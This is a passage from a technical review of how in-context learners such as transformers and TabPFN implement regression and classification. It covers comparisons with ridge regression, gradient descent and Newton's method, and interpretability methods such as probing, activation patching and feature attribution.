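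When the experimenters added noise of variance σ² and drew the coefficients with variance τ², the best match became ridge regression with a penalty of σ²/τ². This held for every combination of variances they tried. The theory of the target rule also predicts this, because that ridge estimate is the posterior mean under a normal prior with normal noise. As σ goes to zero, the ridge estimate becomes the least squares estimate, so the noiseless result is a special case.

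A match with the target rule mostly shows that training worked, because any well-trained network would match it, however it did the calculation. The smaller networks are more informative because they fell short of the target. One-layer networks came closest to a single gradient step, though Akyürek and colleagues note that the fit was poor in absolute terms. Networks with two to four layers came closest to ridge regression, even though the data had no noise, and those with eight or more matched least squares. Activation vectors of length 16 were enough for ridge-like predictions with eight predictors, and vectors of length 32 were enough with sixteen. The ridge construction would need much longer vectors, so the trained networks were probably not carrying it out.

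### Gradient descent or a second-order method

The idea that transformers run gradient descent internally comes partly from the form of attention. Starting from zero, one gradient step of size η gives a prediction at a new input x* of

η Σ (xᵢᵀx*) yᵢ.

This is a sum of the outcomes, each weighted by how similar its input is to x*. One attention layer can compute it directly if the designer leaves out the usual normalization of the weights, which gives what is called linear attention. According to the review of earlier work in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2023), von Oswald and colleagues argued in 2022 that each layer performs one gradient update, and Mahankali and colleagues later showed that gradient descent attains the lowest possible training loss for a single layer of linear attention.

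Fu and colleagues argue that deeper transformers do something faster. Their main candidate is Iterative Newton, a second-order method, meaning that it uses the curvature of the error as well as its slope. It improves an estimate M of the inverse of S = XᵀX by the rule

Mₖ₊₁ = 2Mₖ − MₖSMₖ,

and multiplies the result by Xᵀy to obtain coefficients.

In the worked example, S is the number 5. Both methods start from the slope 0.6, which corresponds to M = 0.1. Three further gradient steps of size 0.1 give 0.9, 1.05 and 1.125, while three Newton updates give 0.9, 1.125 and 1.195. Each gradient step halves the remaining distance to 1.2. Each Newton update squares the error, measured as a fraction of 1.2, so the fraction goes from 1/2 to 1/4, 1/16 and 1/256. From this starting point, k Newton updates give exactly the same slope as 2ᵏ − 1 gradient steps.

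Both methods therefore reach the least-squares solution, and they pass through the same estimates on the way. The rate at which a network's estimates approach that solution from layer to layer can distinguish the two methods, but its final prediction cannot.

To measure that rate, Fu and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer on problems with 20 predictors and up to 40 examples. They then froze it and trained a new output layer on each layer's activations to get a prediction from every depth. For each depth, they found how many Newton updates and how many gradient steps produced errors most similar to the network's. Between layers 3 and 9, each layer made about as much progress as three Newton updates. The matching number of gradient steps grew exponentially with depth, and some single layers made as much progress as hundreds of steps.

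The second test used ill-conditioned data, in which the inputs vary much more in some directions than in others. If the curvature of the error is 100 in one direction and 1 in another, gradient descent must use small steps to avoid overshooting in the steep direction. Even at the best step size, the error in the flat direction shrinks by only 2% per step. Reducing it a thousandfold takes about 345 steps, compared with nine Newton updates from the same start. In the experiment, half the directions had a variance of 100 and half a variance of 1, with a new orientation for each dataset. The network's predictions matched those of 21 Newton updates, the same number as on well-conditioned data. Gradient descent needed 2,000 steps, so the network's twelve layers could not have achieved this by each doing one gradient descent step.

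This is strong evidence against plain gradient descent in these networks. It is weaker evidence for Newton's method in particular, and Fu and colleagues don't claim that the networks use it. BFGS, another fast method that builds up an estimate of the curvature, showed the same linear relation to the layers. Fu and colleagues also prove that a transformer with k + 8 layers can carry out k Newton updates, but their construction performs one update per layer and the trained network about three, so the construction can't describe what the trained network does. Vladymyrov and colleagues later found a variant of gradient descent that reaches second-order rates by approximating the inverse implicitly. Fu and colleagues see this as support for their view. It also means that the dispute is partly about which methods to call gradient descent.

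They also trained an LSTM, which has limited memory. Its average error was about that of five Newton updates, so comparing errors alone would have suggested an unfinished Newton's method. But when they queried it on examples it had already seen, it was more accurate on recent examples than on early ones. This is typical of gradient descent on one example at a time, whereas five Newton updates treat all examples alike.

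### What later work adds

*Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) suggests that transformers trained on regression may not implement any standard algorithm in full. The paper trained a 12-layer transformer on noiseless problems with 20 equations and 5 unknowns, then changed the distribution of the outcomes without changing the spectra of the input matrices. Gradient descent would converge as quickly as before, but the transformer's accuracy fell sharply. A model with a different architecture, BaseConv, had 10,000 times less error on the unfamiliar outcomes when applied iteratively.

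That paper presents the failure as evidence against gradient descent. The failure is equally strong evidence against Newton's method, ridge regression and least squares, because all of them are linear in the outcomes. With any of these methods, multiplying every outcome by ten also multiplies the prediction by ten, whatever the training data looked like. The close matches of 2022 and 2023 therefore describe the networks only on data like their training data. On other data, Newton's method may describe the networks no better than gradient descent does.

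Two papers that present transformers for linear regression describe the experimental evidence that training produces gradient descent as still unclear. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) constructs a small transformer with linear attention that outputs the least-squares estimate directly. The paper notes that a network this small may have too few layers for enough gradient steps, and that several kinds of solver may exist within it. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (2026) gives a similar construction with masked attention.

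Plain gradient descent, with one step per layer, poorly describes the deeper transformers that Fu and colleagues studied. A method with a second-order convergence rate fits them better on data like their training data. No study covered here identifies a general algorithm that a trained transformer continues to follow on unfamiliar data.

The variety of training tasks also changes the target rule. Akyürek, Fu and their colleagues drew new coefficients for every dataset. Suppose training instead used only two slopes, 1 and 2, equally often, with noise of variance 1. The posterior mean is an average of 1 and 2, weighted by how well each slope fits the data. For the points (1, 2) and (2, 2) it is 1.18, which is easy to mistake for the least-squares slope of 1.2. For the points (1, 5) and (2, 10), which lie on a line of slope 5, it is almost exactly 2, the highest possible average of the two slopes.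 For the same points, least squares gives 5 and ridge regression with a penalty of 1 gives 4.17.

A network trained on a short list of tasks could look like a regression algorithm even though its target rule only chooses among remembered answers. Its loss on the training tasks would not reveal the difference. To detect it, an experimenter has to test the network on tasks whose coefficients are far from all those used in training.

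### Plotting TabPFN's predictions

For linear regression, the experimenters knew the target rule and had a short list of candidate procedures to compare the network with. Nobody can write down the target rule for TabPFN, so the choice of comparison is less obvious. In *What exactly has TabPFN learned to do?*, McCarter (2025) mostly worked without candidates. He gave version 1 of TabPFN tiny classification datasets and plotted the predicted probabilities.

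McCarter's smallest dataset had one feature and two rows, a red case at −1 and a green case at +1. Logistic regression would give a smooth curve rising from red to green. TabPFN's curve wiggled slightly between the two points and drifted back towards uncertainty far outside them. Ensembling, a standard option that averages several passes with the features and class labels in different orders, removed most of the wiggle and kept the general shape. McCarter also tried to reproduce the curve with simple weighted votes in which closer rows count for more. Weighting by the inverse square root of distance came reasonably close between the two points, but no simple formula matched the curve exactly.

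Copying both cases up to 64 times didn't visibly change the predictions. Attention averages over the cases, so it loses the number of copies, just as it lost the number of flips in the coin-flipping PFN. Copying only the red case made red more probable on its own side, as expected, but also made green more probable on the other side. McCarter could not tell whether this was a good response to the kind of data TabPFN had trained on or an artefact of its architecture or training.

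He found no sign that the network could continue a periodic pattern. As the number of cycles of alternating colours in the data increased, the predictions moved towards 0.5. On two-dimensional data with one row per class, the network's predictions with ensembling resembled those of a nearest-neighbour rule, which gives each new case the class of the closest row. Without ensembling, the predicted regions were disconnected and made little sense. The resemblance is therefore a property of the whole software package, including the averaging, rather than of a single pass through the network.

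McCarter repeated the plots on version 2, which by default adds a feature that tells duplicate rows apart. The small one- and two-dimensional examples came out worse, with bumpy probability curves. He also tested version 2 on parity, which is whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. Given 127 of the 1,024 possible ten-digit strings as context, it predicted the parity of the held-out strings with over 99% accuracy. A nearest-neighbour rule does badly on this task because changing one digit always changes the answer, so when every other string is available, the closest ones all have the wrong label. A description that fits TabPFN on one family of datasets, or in one version, can therefore fail on another. McCarter likewise attributes his results to one particular set of trained weights, not to the method.

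### TabPFN and the LASSO

*TabPFN* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compares version 2 of the model with methods designed for sparse regression, where only a few of many predictors matter. The LASSO penalizes the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, which sets many coefficients to zero but also shrinks the rest. Two later methods, SCAD and MCP, ease the penalty on large coefficients to avoid that bias.

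The simulated datasets had 100 predictors, between 1 and 30 of which had a coefficient of 1, while the rest had a coefficient of 0. TabPFN tended to predict new outcomes better than the LASSO when ten or fewer predictors mattered, and its advantage was greater when the samples were larger and less noisy. It tended to predict better than SCAD and MCP when five or more predictors mattered and when the samples were small or noisy. The penalties for the competing methods were tuned on a separate validation set of 1,000 cases, while TabPFN was not tuned.

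TabPFN doesn't return coefficients, so Zhang and colleagues fitted a least-squares regression to its fitted values. They had some reason to expect this to work, since plots of the predictions against each relevant predictor were roughly linear unless the noise was heavy. The table gives the errors in estimating coefficients whose true value was 1, for 500 rows with uncorrelated predictors and a signal variance 1.22 times the noise variance.

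| Predictors that matter | Part of the error | TabPFN v2 | LASSO | SCAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Squared bias | 0.0004 | 0.0172 | 0.0001 |
| 5 | Variance | 0.0081 | 0.0085 | 0.0077 |
| 30 | Squared bias | 0.0387 | 0.0301 | 0.0011 |
| 30 | Variance | 0.0783 | 0.0579 | 0.0707 |

TabPFN looks like SCAD when there are five relevant predictors, with almost none of the LASSO's bias, but it is more biased than the LASSO when there are thirty. None of these penalties alone describes it.

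When all 100 coefficients were 1, TabPFN did much worse than ordinary least squares, and larger samples didn't help. This is evidence that TabPFN doesn't work like least squares, which would have improved with more data. Zhang and colleagues suspect that such dense linear relationships are rare in TabPFN's task distribution, but they could not check because the roughly 130 million synthetic training datasets are proprietary. If they are right, we can infer from the pattern of successes and failures that the prior favours outcomes that depend on few predictors.

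### How predictions respond to the context labels

A way to study a PFN without a list of candidates is to change one outcome in its context slightly and record how the predictions move. Zheng, Gordon and colleagues (2025), in *From Tables to Signals*, collect these responses in a matrix that they call the context kernel,

Rⱼᵢ = ∂ŷⱼ/∂yᵢ,

where ŷⱼ is the prediction for query j and yᵢ is the outcome in context row i. A row of R shows how much each observation influences one prediction.

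For ridge regression with a penalty of 1 and inputs 1 and 2, each entry of R is the product of the query and the context input, divided by 6. At x = 1 the entries are 1/6 and 1/3, so outcomes of 2 and 2 give the prediction of 1.0 found earlier. A gradient step of size 1/6 has the same matrix, which is why no choice of outcomes could distinguish the two procedures. When the queries are the context inputs, R also shows which patterns in the outcomes the predictions preserve. Outcomes proportional to the inputs, such as (1, 2), shrink to 5/6 of their size. The pattern (2, −1) gives predictions of zero, because the best-fitting line through the origin has slope zero.

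Zheng and colleagues computed this matrix for TabPFN with 64, 512 and 4,096 evenly spaced points on a line. The matrix's eigenvalues, which measure how strongly TabPFN reproduces each pattern, fell off more slowly with more points. So TabPFN reproduced only slow variation from a small sample and followed faster variation as the sample grew. By contrast, the frequencies that an ordinary neural network trained on one dataset can fit depend mainly on its design and on how long it trains.

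They also state that R approaches the identity matrix as the sample grows, so that each prediction at a context point reproduces the outcome there. That claim goes beyond their evidence, because their argument uses a single attention layer for intuition and their setting samples a function without noise. On noisy data, a matrix close to the identity would make the predictions copy the noise.

For ridge regression, R depends only on the inputs, so one matrix describes the response to any outcomes. For a PFN, R might also change with the outcomes. *The Standardization Trap* (Nguyen, Chesneau and Bhan, 2026) illustrates this possibility with house prices. A fixed-weight method chooses the weight of each nearby sale from its location and features. Another method might give less weight to one unusually high price, but give it more weight if neighbouring houses had also sold for a lot.

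This test is difficult because the software standardizes the outcomes before passing them to the network, so their mean is 0 and their squares sum to n. A network's formula could contain the term q(Σyᵢ² − n), which is always zero for standardized outcomes and so affects no prediction. But the term's derivative with respect to yᵢ is 2qyᵢ, so calculating R inside the network would show responses that vary with the outcomes, even if every actual prediction used fixed weights.

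Nguyen and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring curvature, or how the responses themselves change, only along changes that keep the outcomes standardized. They first subtract the curvature that a fixed-weight method could produce. They then subtract whatever could arise from transforming each outcome separately, for example by capping extreme values, and adding the results. Any remaining curvature must come from one outcome changing the influence of another.

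They applied this to five public models, including TabPFN-v2.6 and TabPFN-v3, on four regression datasets with 256 context rows. The fixed-weight description failed for all five models on every dataset. Interactions between outcomes accounted for an average of 63% of the squared curvature left after the first subtraction (73% for TabPFN-v2.6 and 71% for TabPFN-v3). On the two datasets where they also tested untrained copies of the networks, this share was at most 3.4% in the copies and at least 29% in the trained networks, so the interaction arises mainly through training. Most of it passed through the attention scores, which determine how much each row influences another. Ignoring that route when computing the derivatives reduced the interaction measure by 85% on average.

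The theory of the target rule predicts such interactions. A Gaussian process with a known kernel gives each outcome a fixed weight, but when the kernel is uncertain, the outcomes affect the weights by changing which kernels are plausible. However, Nguyen and colleagues point out that a local regression that reweights neighbours by their outcomes would also show interactions, and their test can't distinguish between these explanations. The test also doesn't show whether the interactions improve accuracy, because it never removes them from the prediction.

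Fixed weights still work as an approximation. When Nguyen and colleagues drew new outcomes from the same underlying task, the best fixed weighting explained a median of 72% of the variation in a model's predictions. That might be enough for a rough account of which rows matter, but fixed weights would be unreliable for working out how the predictions change when one of the outcomes is a recording error.

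### What an output match can establish

These experiments are most conclusive when they reject a candidate procedure. One well-chosen dataset, measured accurately, can rule out a candidate entirely, because two estimators that give different answers on the same dataset can't be the same estimator. If the effect of one outcome on the estimate depends on the other outcomes, that rules out every fixed-weight method, including ridge regression with any penalty and gradient descent with any fixed number and size of steps.

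The best match for a network depends on which candidate procedures are compared and which datasets are used in the test. Suppose the average squared difference between a network's predictions and those of ridge regression is 0.01. At most 1% of test cases can then have a squared difference above 1, but the average doesn't show which cases those are, or how the predictions compare on datasets that the test distribution never produces. Adding a candidate can also change which one matches best. Without Newton's method in the comparison, gradient descent with enough steps would have seemed a good description of the transformers that Fu and colleagues trained.

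A match is useful within the range where it holds, even if the network's internal method is unknown. If a network matches ridge regression with a penalty of 1 on data like the worked example, its slope will on average be about 5/6 of the true slope, because ridge regression has that bias. The user can correct for the bias or accept it. However, evidence that the network computes the sums Σxᵢ² and Σxᵢyᵢ has to come from its activations.

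## Reading and altering the network's internal quantities

To find out whether a network computes sums such as Σxᵢ² and Σxᵢyᵢ, researchers look for them in its activations, then alter the activations to see whether the output changes. The second step is needed because finding a sum shows only that the activations contain information about it, not that the network uses that information.

### Three methods on a small example

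A hypothetical network has one hidden layer with three activations, h₁ = Σxᵢyᵢ, h₂ = Σxᵢ² and h₃ = Σyᵢ. Its output is h₁/(h₂ + 1), the ridge slope with a penalty of 1, so h₃ has no effect on the output. For dataset A, with the points (1, 2) and (2, 2), the activations are 6, 5 and 4 and the output is 1.0. For dataset B, with the points (1, 3) and (2, 3), the activations are 9, 5 and 6 and the output is 1.5.

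A researcher who doesn't know how this network works can use a linear probe to look for Σxᵢyᵢ:

1. Choose many datasets and calculate Σxᵢyᵢ for each.
2. Run the network on each dataset, with its weights fixed, and record the activations at one layer.
3. On some of the datasets, fit a linear regression that predicts Σxᵢyᵢ from the activations.
4. On the others, calculate R², the share of the variation in Σxᵢyᵢ that the regression predicts.

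An R² near 1 means that the quantity is linearly decodable from that layer, but not necessarily that the network uses it. If every dataset in the experiment had the inputs 1 and 2 and two equal outcomes, as A and B do, Σxᵢyᵢ would always be 1.5 times Σyᵢ. The probe could then succeed with h₃ alone, which the network does not use.

A flexible probe, such as a small neural network, may also do the work of calculating the quantity from activations that only preserve the data. The usual control is to repeat the experiment on a network with the same architecture but random weights. If the probe succeeds there too, its success is not evidence of anything the trained network learned.

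Activation patching, which He and colleagues used on their recurrent networks, tests for use. The researcher runs the network on B, stores its activations, and then runs it on A with one activation replaced by the value from B. Setting h₁ to 9 changes the output from 1.0 to 1.5, which is B's answer, while setting h₃ to 6 leaves it at 1.0. A common measure of the causal effect is

CE = 1 − (ŷ_patched − ŷ_B)² / (ŷ_A − ŷ_B)²,

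with both squared differences averaged over the queries. It is 0 if the prediction doesn't move and 1 if it moves all the way to B's. Because of the squares, a patch that moves the output halfway, to 1.25, scores 0.75. As a control, the researcher patches the same number of activations chosen at random. A related method, ablation, removes a component instead of replacing its activations.

The logit lens is useful for networks with many layers. It passes an intermediate layer's activations directly to the output head, the final part of the network that turns activations into a prediction. This requires no training. If the prediction is good, the layer already contains the answer in the form the head needs. If it is poor, a probe on the same layer can help establish whether the answer is absent or present in another form.

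In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that language model researchers often confuse these kinds of evidence. A probe may be highly accurate even though shifting activations along its direction does not reliably change the model's behaviour. They add that a successful intervention supports a claim about the tested conditions, but does not show that the mechanism found is the only one or that the effect extends to new inputs.

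### Probing TabPFN v2

Akyürek and colleagues compared transformers with classical estimators and also probed the transformers. They found preliminary evidence that late layers non-linearly encode regression coefficients and moment matrices, which contain sums of products of the data. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (Gupta, Sethi and Kumar, 2026) uses probes to study TabPFN v2, which has 12 layers and represents each table cell with its own activation vector.

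They generated datasets from the formula z = αx + βy with different coefficients, gave each one to TabPFN separately, and trained a single probe to recover α and β from all the resulting activations. The probe fitted poorly even on its training data. They then combined the datasets into one large table with an extra column, the switch, that determined which pair of coefficients applied to each row. Probes trained on the activations from this table recovered the coefficients well. Their performance improved sharply at layer 6 and dropped at the last layer.

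Gupta, Sethi and Kumar think the successful probes probably recognized signatures of the individual datasets, and they do not conclude that TabPFN represents coefficients in a universal form. If a switch value of 7 always goes with the coefficients 2 and −1, a probe that can tell which rows have that value can return those coefficients even if the network has estimated neither. The probe's input excluded the activations of the switch column, but attention between columns can copy the switch value into other cells of the same row. Testing the probe on coefficient pairs missing from its training data would help distinguish the two explanations.

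Gupta, Sethi and Kumar also used the formula z = a·b + c, where the product is a natural intermediate step. A linear probe recovered a·b well in the middle layers, again with a sharp rise at layer 6, and less well in later layers. They take this as evidence that TabPFN multiplies first and then adds. But if a row's activations contain both z and c in linear form, the probe can recover a·b as z − c, even if the network never computed the product separately. Probes could also recover z by layer 5, so the timing doesn't show that the product came first.

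When Gupta, Sethi and Kumar applied the logit lens to the linear formula, it gave the right answer only from about layer 7 or 8. A linear probe could therefore decode the answer two or three layers before the output head could have read it, which they describe as a degree of inefficiency on simple tasks. Their evidence for early decodability is better for a·b + c than for the linear formula, because by layer 5 the cell that holds the answer also contained copies of the inputs. A linear probe can calculate αx + βy from copies of x and y if the coefficients are fixed, but it can't calculate a·b from copies of a and b. They did not alter the activations in any of these experiments, and they leave patching to future work.

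### Where predictions form

In *Is One Layer Enough?*, Rezaei Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger (2026) found a similar delay on real classification tasks. They studied six tabular models, including three versions of TabPFN, on 49 small and medium-sized datasets. They used the logit lens and also trained a separate output head for each layer on synthetic data. In all six models, these heads predicted well from early layers, and did so earlier and more reliably than the original head.

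They also skipped layers one at a time. In most models, skipping an early layer did the most damage, and skipping a middle or late layer did little. The layer-specific heads showed that predictions often got worse immediately after a skipped layer and then recovered over the following layers. This self-repair complicates ablation, because a small change in the final output does not prove that the skipped layer did nothing; later layers may have compensated for its absence.

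Layers that overlap this much may all perform roughly the same refinement. To test this, Rezaei Balef and colleagues trained a small network similar to TabPFN v2 in which a single layer runs six times. It performed almost as well as a network with six different layers and used only 20% of the parameters. Running the single layer only once was clearly worse. Repeating one operation is therefore enough for a network of this size, but the released models do more than that, since swapping their layers usually harmed the predictions, especially in TabPFN v2.

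*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (Biloš, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) places the decisive step in TabPFN v2 much later. The average accuracy of their linear probe jumped from 0.47 at layer 8 to 0.78 at layer 9, counting from 0. They trained this probe on context rows, which come with known labels, and tested it on query rows, which do not. Rezaei Balef and colleagues trained their probes only on query rows, because the activations of context rows contain the labels. The two results are compatible if the activations of query rows contain the answer in early layers but don't encode it the same way as context rows until layer 9. The layer at which a prediction appears to form therefore depends partly on how researchers train the probe.

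At layer 9, TabPFN v2's attention also becomes sharp, meaning that each query gives most of its weight to a few context rows. Biloš and colleagues propose that the network then acts as if it were taking a weighted vote of those rows' labels. If a query gives weights of 0.6 and 0.3 to two green rows and 0.1 to a red row, the vote puts the probability of green at 0.9. Over 49 datasets, the probabilities from this vote had a mean correlation of 0.89 with the network's own. Replacing the attention weights at this layer with equal ones reduced accuracy from 0.87 to 0.49, about the accuracy of always choosing the most common class.

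The vote does not describe TabICLv2, another tabular model with similar accuracy. A better rule for that model averages the final activations of the context rows in each class and assigns each query to the class with the nearest average. The table gives the accuracy of both rules on these two models and on a third, Mitra.

| Model | The model itself | Attention vote | Nearest class average |
|---|---|---|---|
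| TabPFN v2 | 0.854 | 0.804 | 0.523 |
| TabICLv2 | 0.864 | 0.470 | 0.854 |
| Mitra | 0.860 | 0.815 | 0.769 |

Equally accurate models can thus reach their predictions in different ways, as the networks that learned modular addition did. Biloš and colleagues stress that their rules are simple descriptions that experiments can refute, "not claims about internal computation". The vote also takes the attention weights as given, and the best predictor they found for those weights, the distance between activations at layer 8, explained only about 48% of their variation.

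In one of their ablations, skipping part of TabPFN v2's first block cut the accuracy of an existing probe at layer 9 by 37.6 percentage points, but a newly trained probe could still recover the labels at better than chance. The label information was still present, but no longer in the form that the later layers had learned to use.

### Attention heads and single neurons

Without an intervention, attention weights only suggest what a network uses. In *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning*, a 2026 study of TabPFN with irrelevant features, heatmaps show attention concentrating on the label in layer 3 and on the two informative features by layer 12. Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, examined the regression model of TabPFN-2.5, which has three attention heads (parallel attention operations) between features in each layer. On the formula a·b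 + c, two heads in the first layer had almost equally concentrated attention. Removing one shifted the predictions by 0.076 standard deviations, more than removing any other head in any layer, while removing the other had almost no effect.

The depth at which a head has the most effect may depend on the task. When the outcome was the square of the sum of 50 features, the same head had its largest effect in layer 16 instead of the first layer. Gupta, Kumar and colleagues caution that two synthetic datasets can't establish a general pattern. They also patched everything that a layer passes on, which restored the correct prediction at every depth, and they take this as a sign that the information is widely distributed. But later layers receive nothing else, so this patch would restore the prediction however the information was distributed, and only patching part of a layer can show where the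 information is.

Some information may be spread over several attention heads. *Causal graph fusion across incomplete cohorts* (2026) tests whether TabPFN v2's attention between features reveals which feature causes which. The score is the chance that a real causal link ranks above a false one, so guessing gives 0.5. Single heads in the classification model averaged 0.51, while probes that combined all six heads of a layer scored 0.60 to 0.68 across the classification and regression models. This modest signal was already present in the first layer.

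Knauer and Rodner (2026), in *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, looked in TabPFN 2.0.9 for single neurons that respond to one concept. A neuron is one of the 192 numbers in a layer's activation vector, so the model's 12 layers have 2,304 neurons. The data described emergency-department patients, and the concepts were groups of diagnosis codes. For each concept, they ranked the neurons by how much information each neuron's activations gave about it. They counted a neuron as selective if it ranked high for one concept and low for the rest.

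Most neurons were not selective. The best neuron passed a significance test on two of the four prediction tasks, and the highest selectivity was 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1, for a last-layer neuron associated with congenital malformations. Knauer and Rodner found no "grandmother cells", their term for neurons that respond almost exclusively to one concept. Because the ranking is relative, some neuron always ranks first for a concept, even if the association is weak. On one task, the chosen neuron had the highest possible rank but a p-value of 1.00. The search also measures only correlation, so it can't show whether the selective neurons affect the predictions.

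### The frequency of a signal

The studies of TabPFN's coefficients and neurons looked for quantities that people find natural. Sharma and colleagues instead looked for one that a Bayesian method would need to infer from the data, namely how rapidly the outcome varies with the input. They gave each network points from a sine wave with a random frequency and phase, averaged its activations over the query points, and trained a linear probe to recover the frequency from this average.

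They tested seven PFNs. Two were trained on functions drawn from Gaussian processes, and four were public tabular models (TabPFN 2.5, TabPFN 3.0, TabICLv2 and TabSwift). The seventh was nanoTabPFN, a small reimplementation of TabPFN that they trained only on decision trees, whose outcomes jump between constant levels and contain no waves. The probe's R² was 0.95 for nanoTabPFN and between 0.97 and 1.00 for the others.

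Controls with random weights show how much of the linear probe's success comes from training. With random weights, its R² fell from 0.998 to 0.18 in one of the Gaussian-process networks and from 0.95 to 0.09 in nanoTabPFN. Training puts the frequency in a form that a weighted sum can recover. A small neural network used as a probe still scored at least 0.99 on the random Gaussian-process network, so its success on the trained one would have shown very little about the effect of training. Random layers can transform the data without losing the information needed to compute the frequency, and a flexible probe can then do that computation.

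In an even simpler test, which required no trained probe, Sharma and colleagues compared the distances between pairs of averaged activation vectors with the differences between the corresponding frequencies. The correlation in TabPFN 2.5 was 0.77, so signals with similar frequencies tended to produce similar activations. The encoding is less clear for complicated signals. When two waves were superimposed, the linear probe's R² for their frequencies and amplitudes was only 0.50, even in the Gaussian-process network that did best on single waves.

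To find out whether the network uses this part of its activations, they patched directions instead of single neurons. A direction is a fixed weighted combination of neurons, and a vector of 192 activations can be split into components along 192 perpendicular directions. They ranked these directions by their correlation with frequency, chose some, and replaced one signal's activations along them with another's. The table gives the average causal effect of patching after the last block in five six-block nanoTabPFN models.

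| Directions replaced | Most correlated with frequency | Random | Least correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| 16 | 0.68 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| 64 | 0.88 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

With 16 directions, the size of the effect varied considerably across the five models (standard deviation 0.23), but the difference from random directions was large. Patching only the most correlated direction had almost no effect, so a strong correlation with frequency does not make a direction sufficient to change the output.

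The experiment shows that a small part of the activations carries most of the data's influence on the prediction, but it is weaker evidence that the frequency itself is responsible. Two waves with the same frequency but different phases require different predictions at the same point, so directions that move a prediction most of the way to the donor signal's must carry more than the frequency. This problem matters most for patches after the last block, where only the output head remains and the activations must already specify the predicted values. Earlier patches leave more of the computation to run. In a Gaussian-process network patched at the second of six blocks, two of 128 directions gave a causal effect of 0.59, compared with 0.02 for two random directions.

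### Patching with real data

Real datasets have no known frequency by which to rank the directions, so Sharma and colleagues ranked them by how much the activations varied along each one. They used eight pairs of real datasets with between 5 and 499 features, including red wines paired with white wines and one batch of gas-sensor readings paired with another. They gave TabPFN 2.5 one dataset from each pair as context and replaced part of its activations with those it had computed from the other dataset, using the same queries in both runs.

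Replacing all 192 directions moved the predictions only 58–94% of the way, because the software rescales its output with the mean and spread of the original context. The percentages below are shares of the effect of replacing all 192. At block 12 of 24, replacing the 64 directions with the most variation produced 85–95% of that effect in seven of the eight pairs and 59% in the eighth, ISOLET, a dataset of spoken letters with 499 features. Replacing 64 random directions produced 6–35%, and replacing the 64 with the least variation produced at most 2%.

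The random directions are an easy baseline to beat, because on average they contain only a third of the variation in the activations, and the top 64 contain more by construction. The results still show that the context acts mainly through a limited part of the activations, but they don't identify what that part represents. In another control, Sharma and colleagues shuffled the donor dataset's outcomes among its rows, which destroyed their relation to the features. The top 64 directions still transferred 93% of the effect.

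### Why frequency carried over between datasets and coefficients did not

Sharma and colleagues could read the frequency from many separate datasets with one probe, while Gupta, Sethi and Kumar could not do the same for coefficients. The choice of target may explain much of the difference. TabPFN's software standardizes the outcomes, so two noiseless datasets with the same inputs and the coefficients (1, 2) and (2, 4) are identical by the time they reach the network, and no probe of its activations could tell them apart. When Gupta, Sethi and Kumar combined the datasets into one table, the software standardized all the outcomes together, which preserved their relative sizes. This may be one reason the coefficient probe began to work, in addition to the dataset signatures that they suspect.

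Rescaling a wave's amplitude does not change its frequency. Sharma and colleagues prove a related result for Gaussian processes. After a single function is rescaled in this way, one can recover the relative weights of its frequency components from it, but not their common scale. One can still recover the positions of the frequency peaks.

The studies also pooled the activations differently. Gupta, Sethi and Kumar joined the activations of all rows into one long vector, so their probe had separate weights for each position in the table, even though the row in a given position had different values in every dataset. Sharma and colleagues averaged over the query points, which cancels much of what is specific to single points and keeps what they share. Their sine-wave datasets also all used the same grid of inputs, so only the outcomes differed. The seven networks they studied did not include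 TabPFN v2. Neither study varied the target, the pooling and the model separately, so the failure with coefficients does not show that TabPFN v2 has no encoding shared across datasets.

### From a located quantity to an algorithm

Suppose a researcher has used probes and patches to establish that a network holds Σxᵢyᵢ after its third layer and that its predictions depend on this sum. To describe the algorithm, the researcher would still have to find out how the earlier layers compute the sum, what the later layers combine it with, and whether both steps stay the same when the dataset contains an outlier or has a hundred times as many rows.

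The work on frequency leaves a similar question open, as Sharma and colleagues acknowledge. They show where the information is and that the network uses it, but not how attention constructs it from the data. Their kernel decoder doesn't answer this, because its steps may differ from the network's. The attention vote, by contrast, specifies how the labels combine but not how the network determines which rows are similar.

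The two findings may be related. Sharma and colleagues suggest that any network trained to do regression on many datasets has to infer how fast the outcome varies, because this determines how far away a context point can be and still be informative. The network would then need to attend to only the nearest rows when the outcome varies rapidly, and to many rows when it varies slowly. To test this, someone could patch the frequency directions in an early layer and measure whether the attention weights in later layers narrow or widen as predicted.

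## Explaining single results and building explicit substitutes

Suppose a hospital gives TabPFN a table D of 500 past patients and asks for the relapse risk of a new patient with record x. The answer, F(x, D), depends on both the record and the table. A doctor who asks why the predicted risk is 0.7 wants an explanation of a single result, so x and D are both fixed. A researcher who asks how risk depends on age among such patients wants to understand the function obtained from one dataset, so D stays fixed while x varies. To understand the rule that turns any table into such a function, the researcher has to vary D too.

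Feature attribution gives each feature a share of a prediction, or of the predictions' accuracy. It can explain a single result or, averaged over many cases, summarize the function for one dataset. It explains little about the rule the estimator applies across datasets, since a feature such as age could play a different role in another dataset.

### Deleting a feature instead of retraining

A feature's Shapley value, a concept from game theory, is the average change in the prediction when that feature is added to the others, taken over every order in which the features could be added. Computing it requires a prediction from every subset of the features, and ten features have 1,024 subsets. A conventional model has to be retrained for each subset. Kernel SHAP, a common shortcut, samples some of the subsets and uses the model trained on all features. It fills in the missing features with values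 from other rows of the data, as if the features were independent.

In *Interpretable Machine Learning for TabPFN*, Rundel, Kobialka and colleagues (2024) deleted features from the input to the first version of TabPFN instead of retraining it. To find out what the network would predict without age, for example, they deleted the age column from the context and the query and ran the network again. The weights stay the same because the context serves as the training data.

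The cost depends mainly on how many pairs of rows attention has to compare. With n context rows, q queries, M sampled subsets and L filled-in copies of each query, it grows as follows:

- Filling in: n² + nqML
- Deleting: (n² + nq)M

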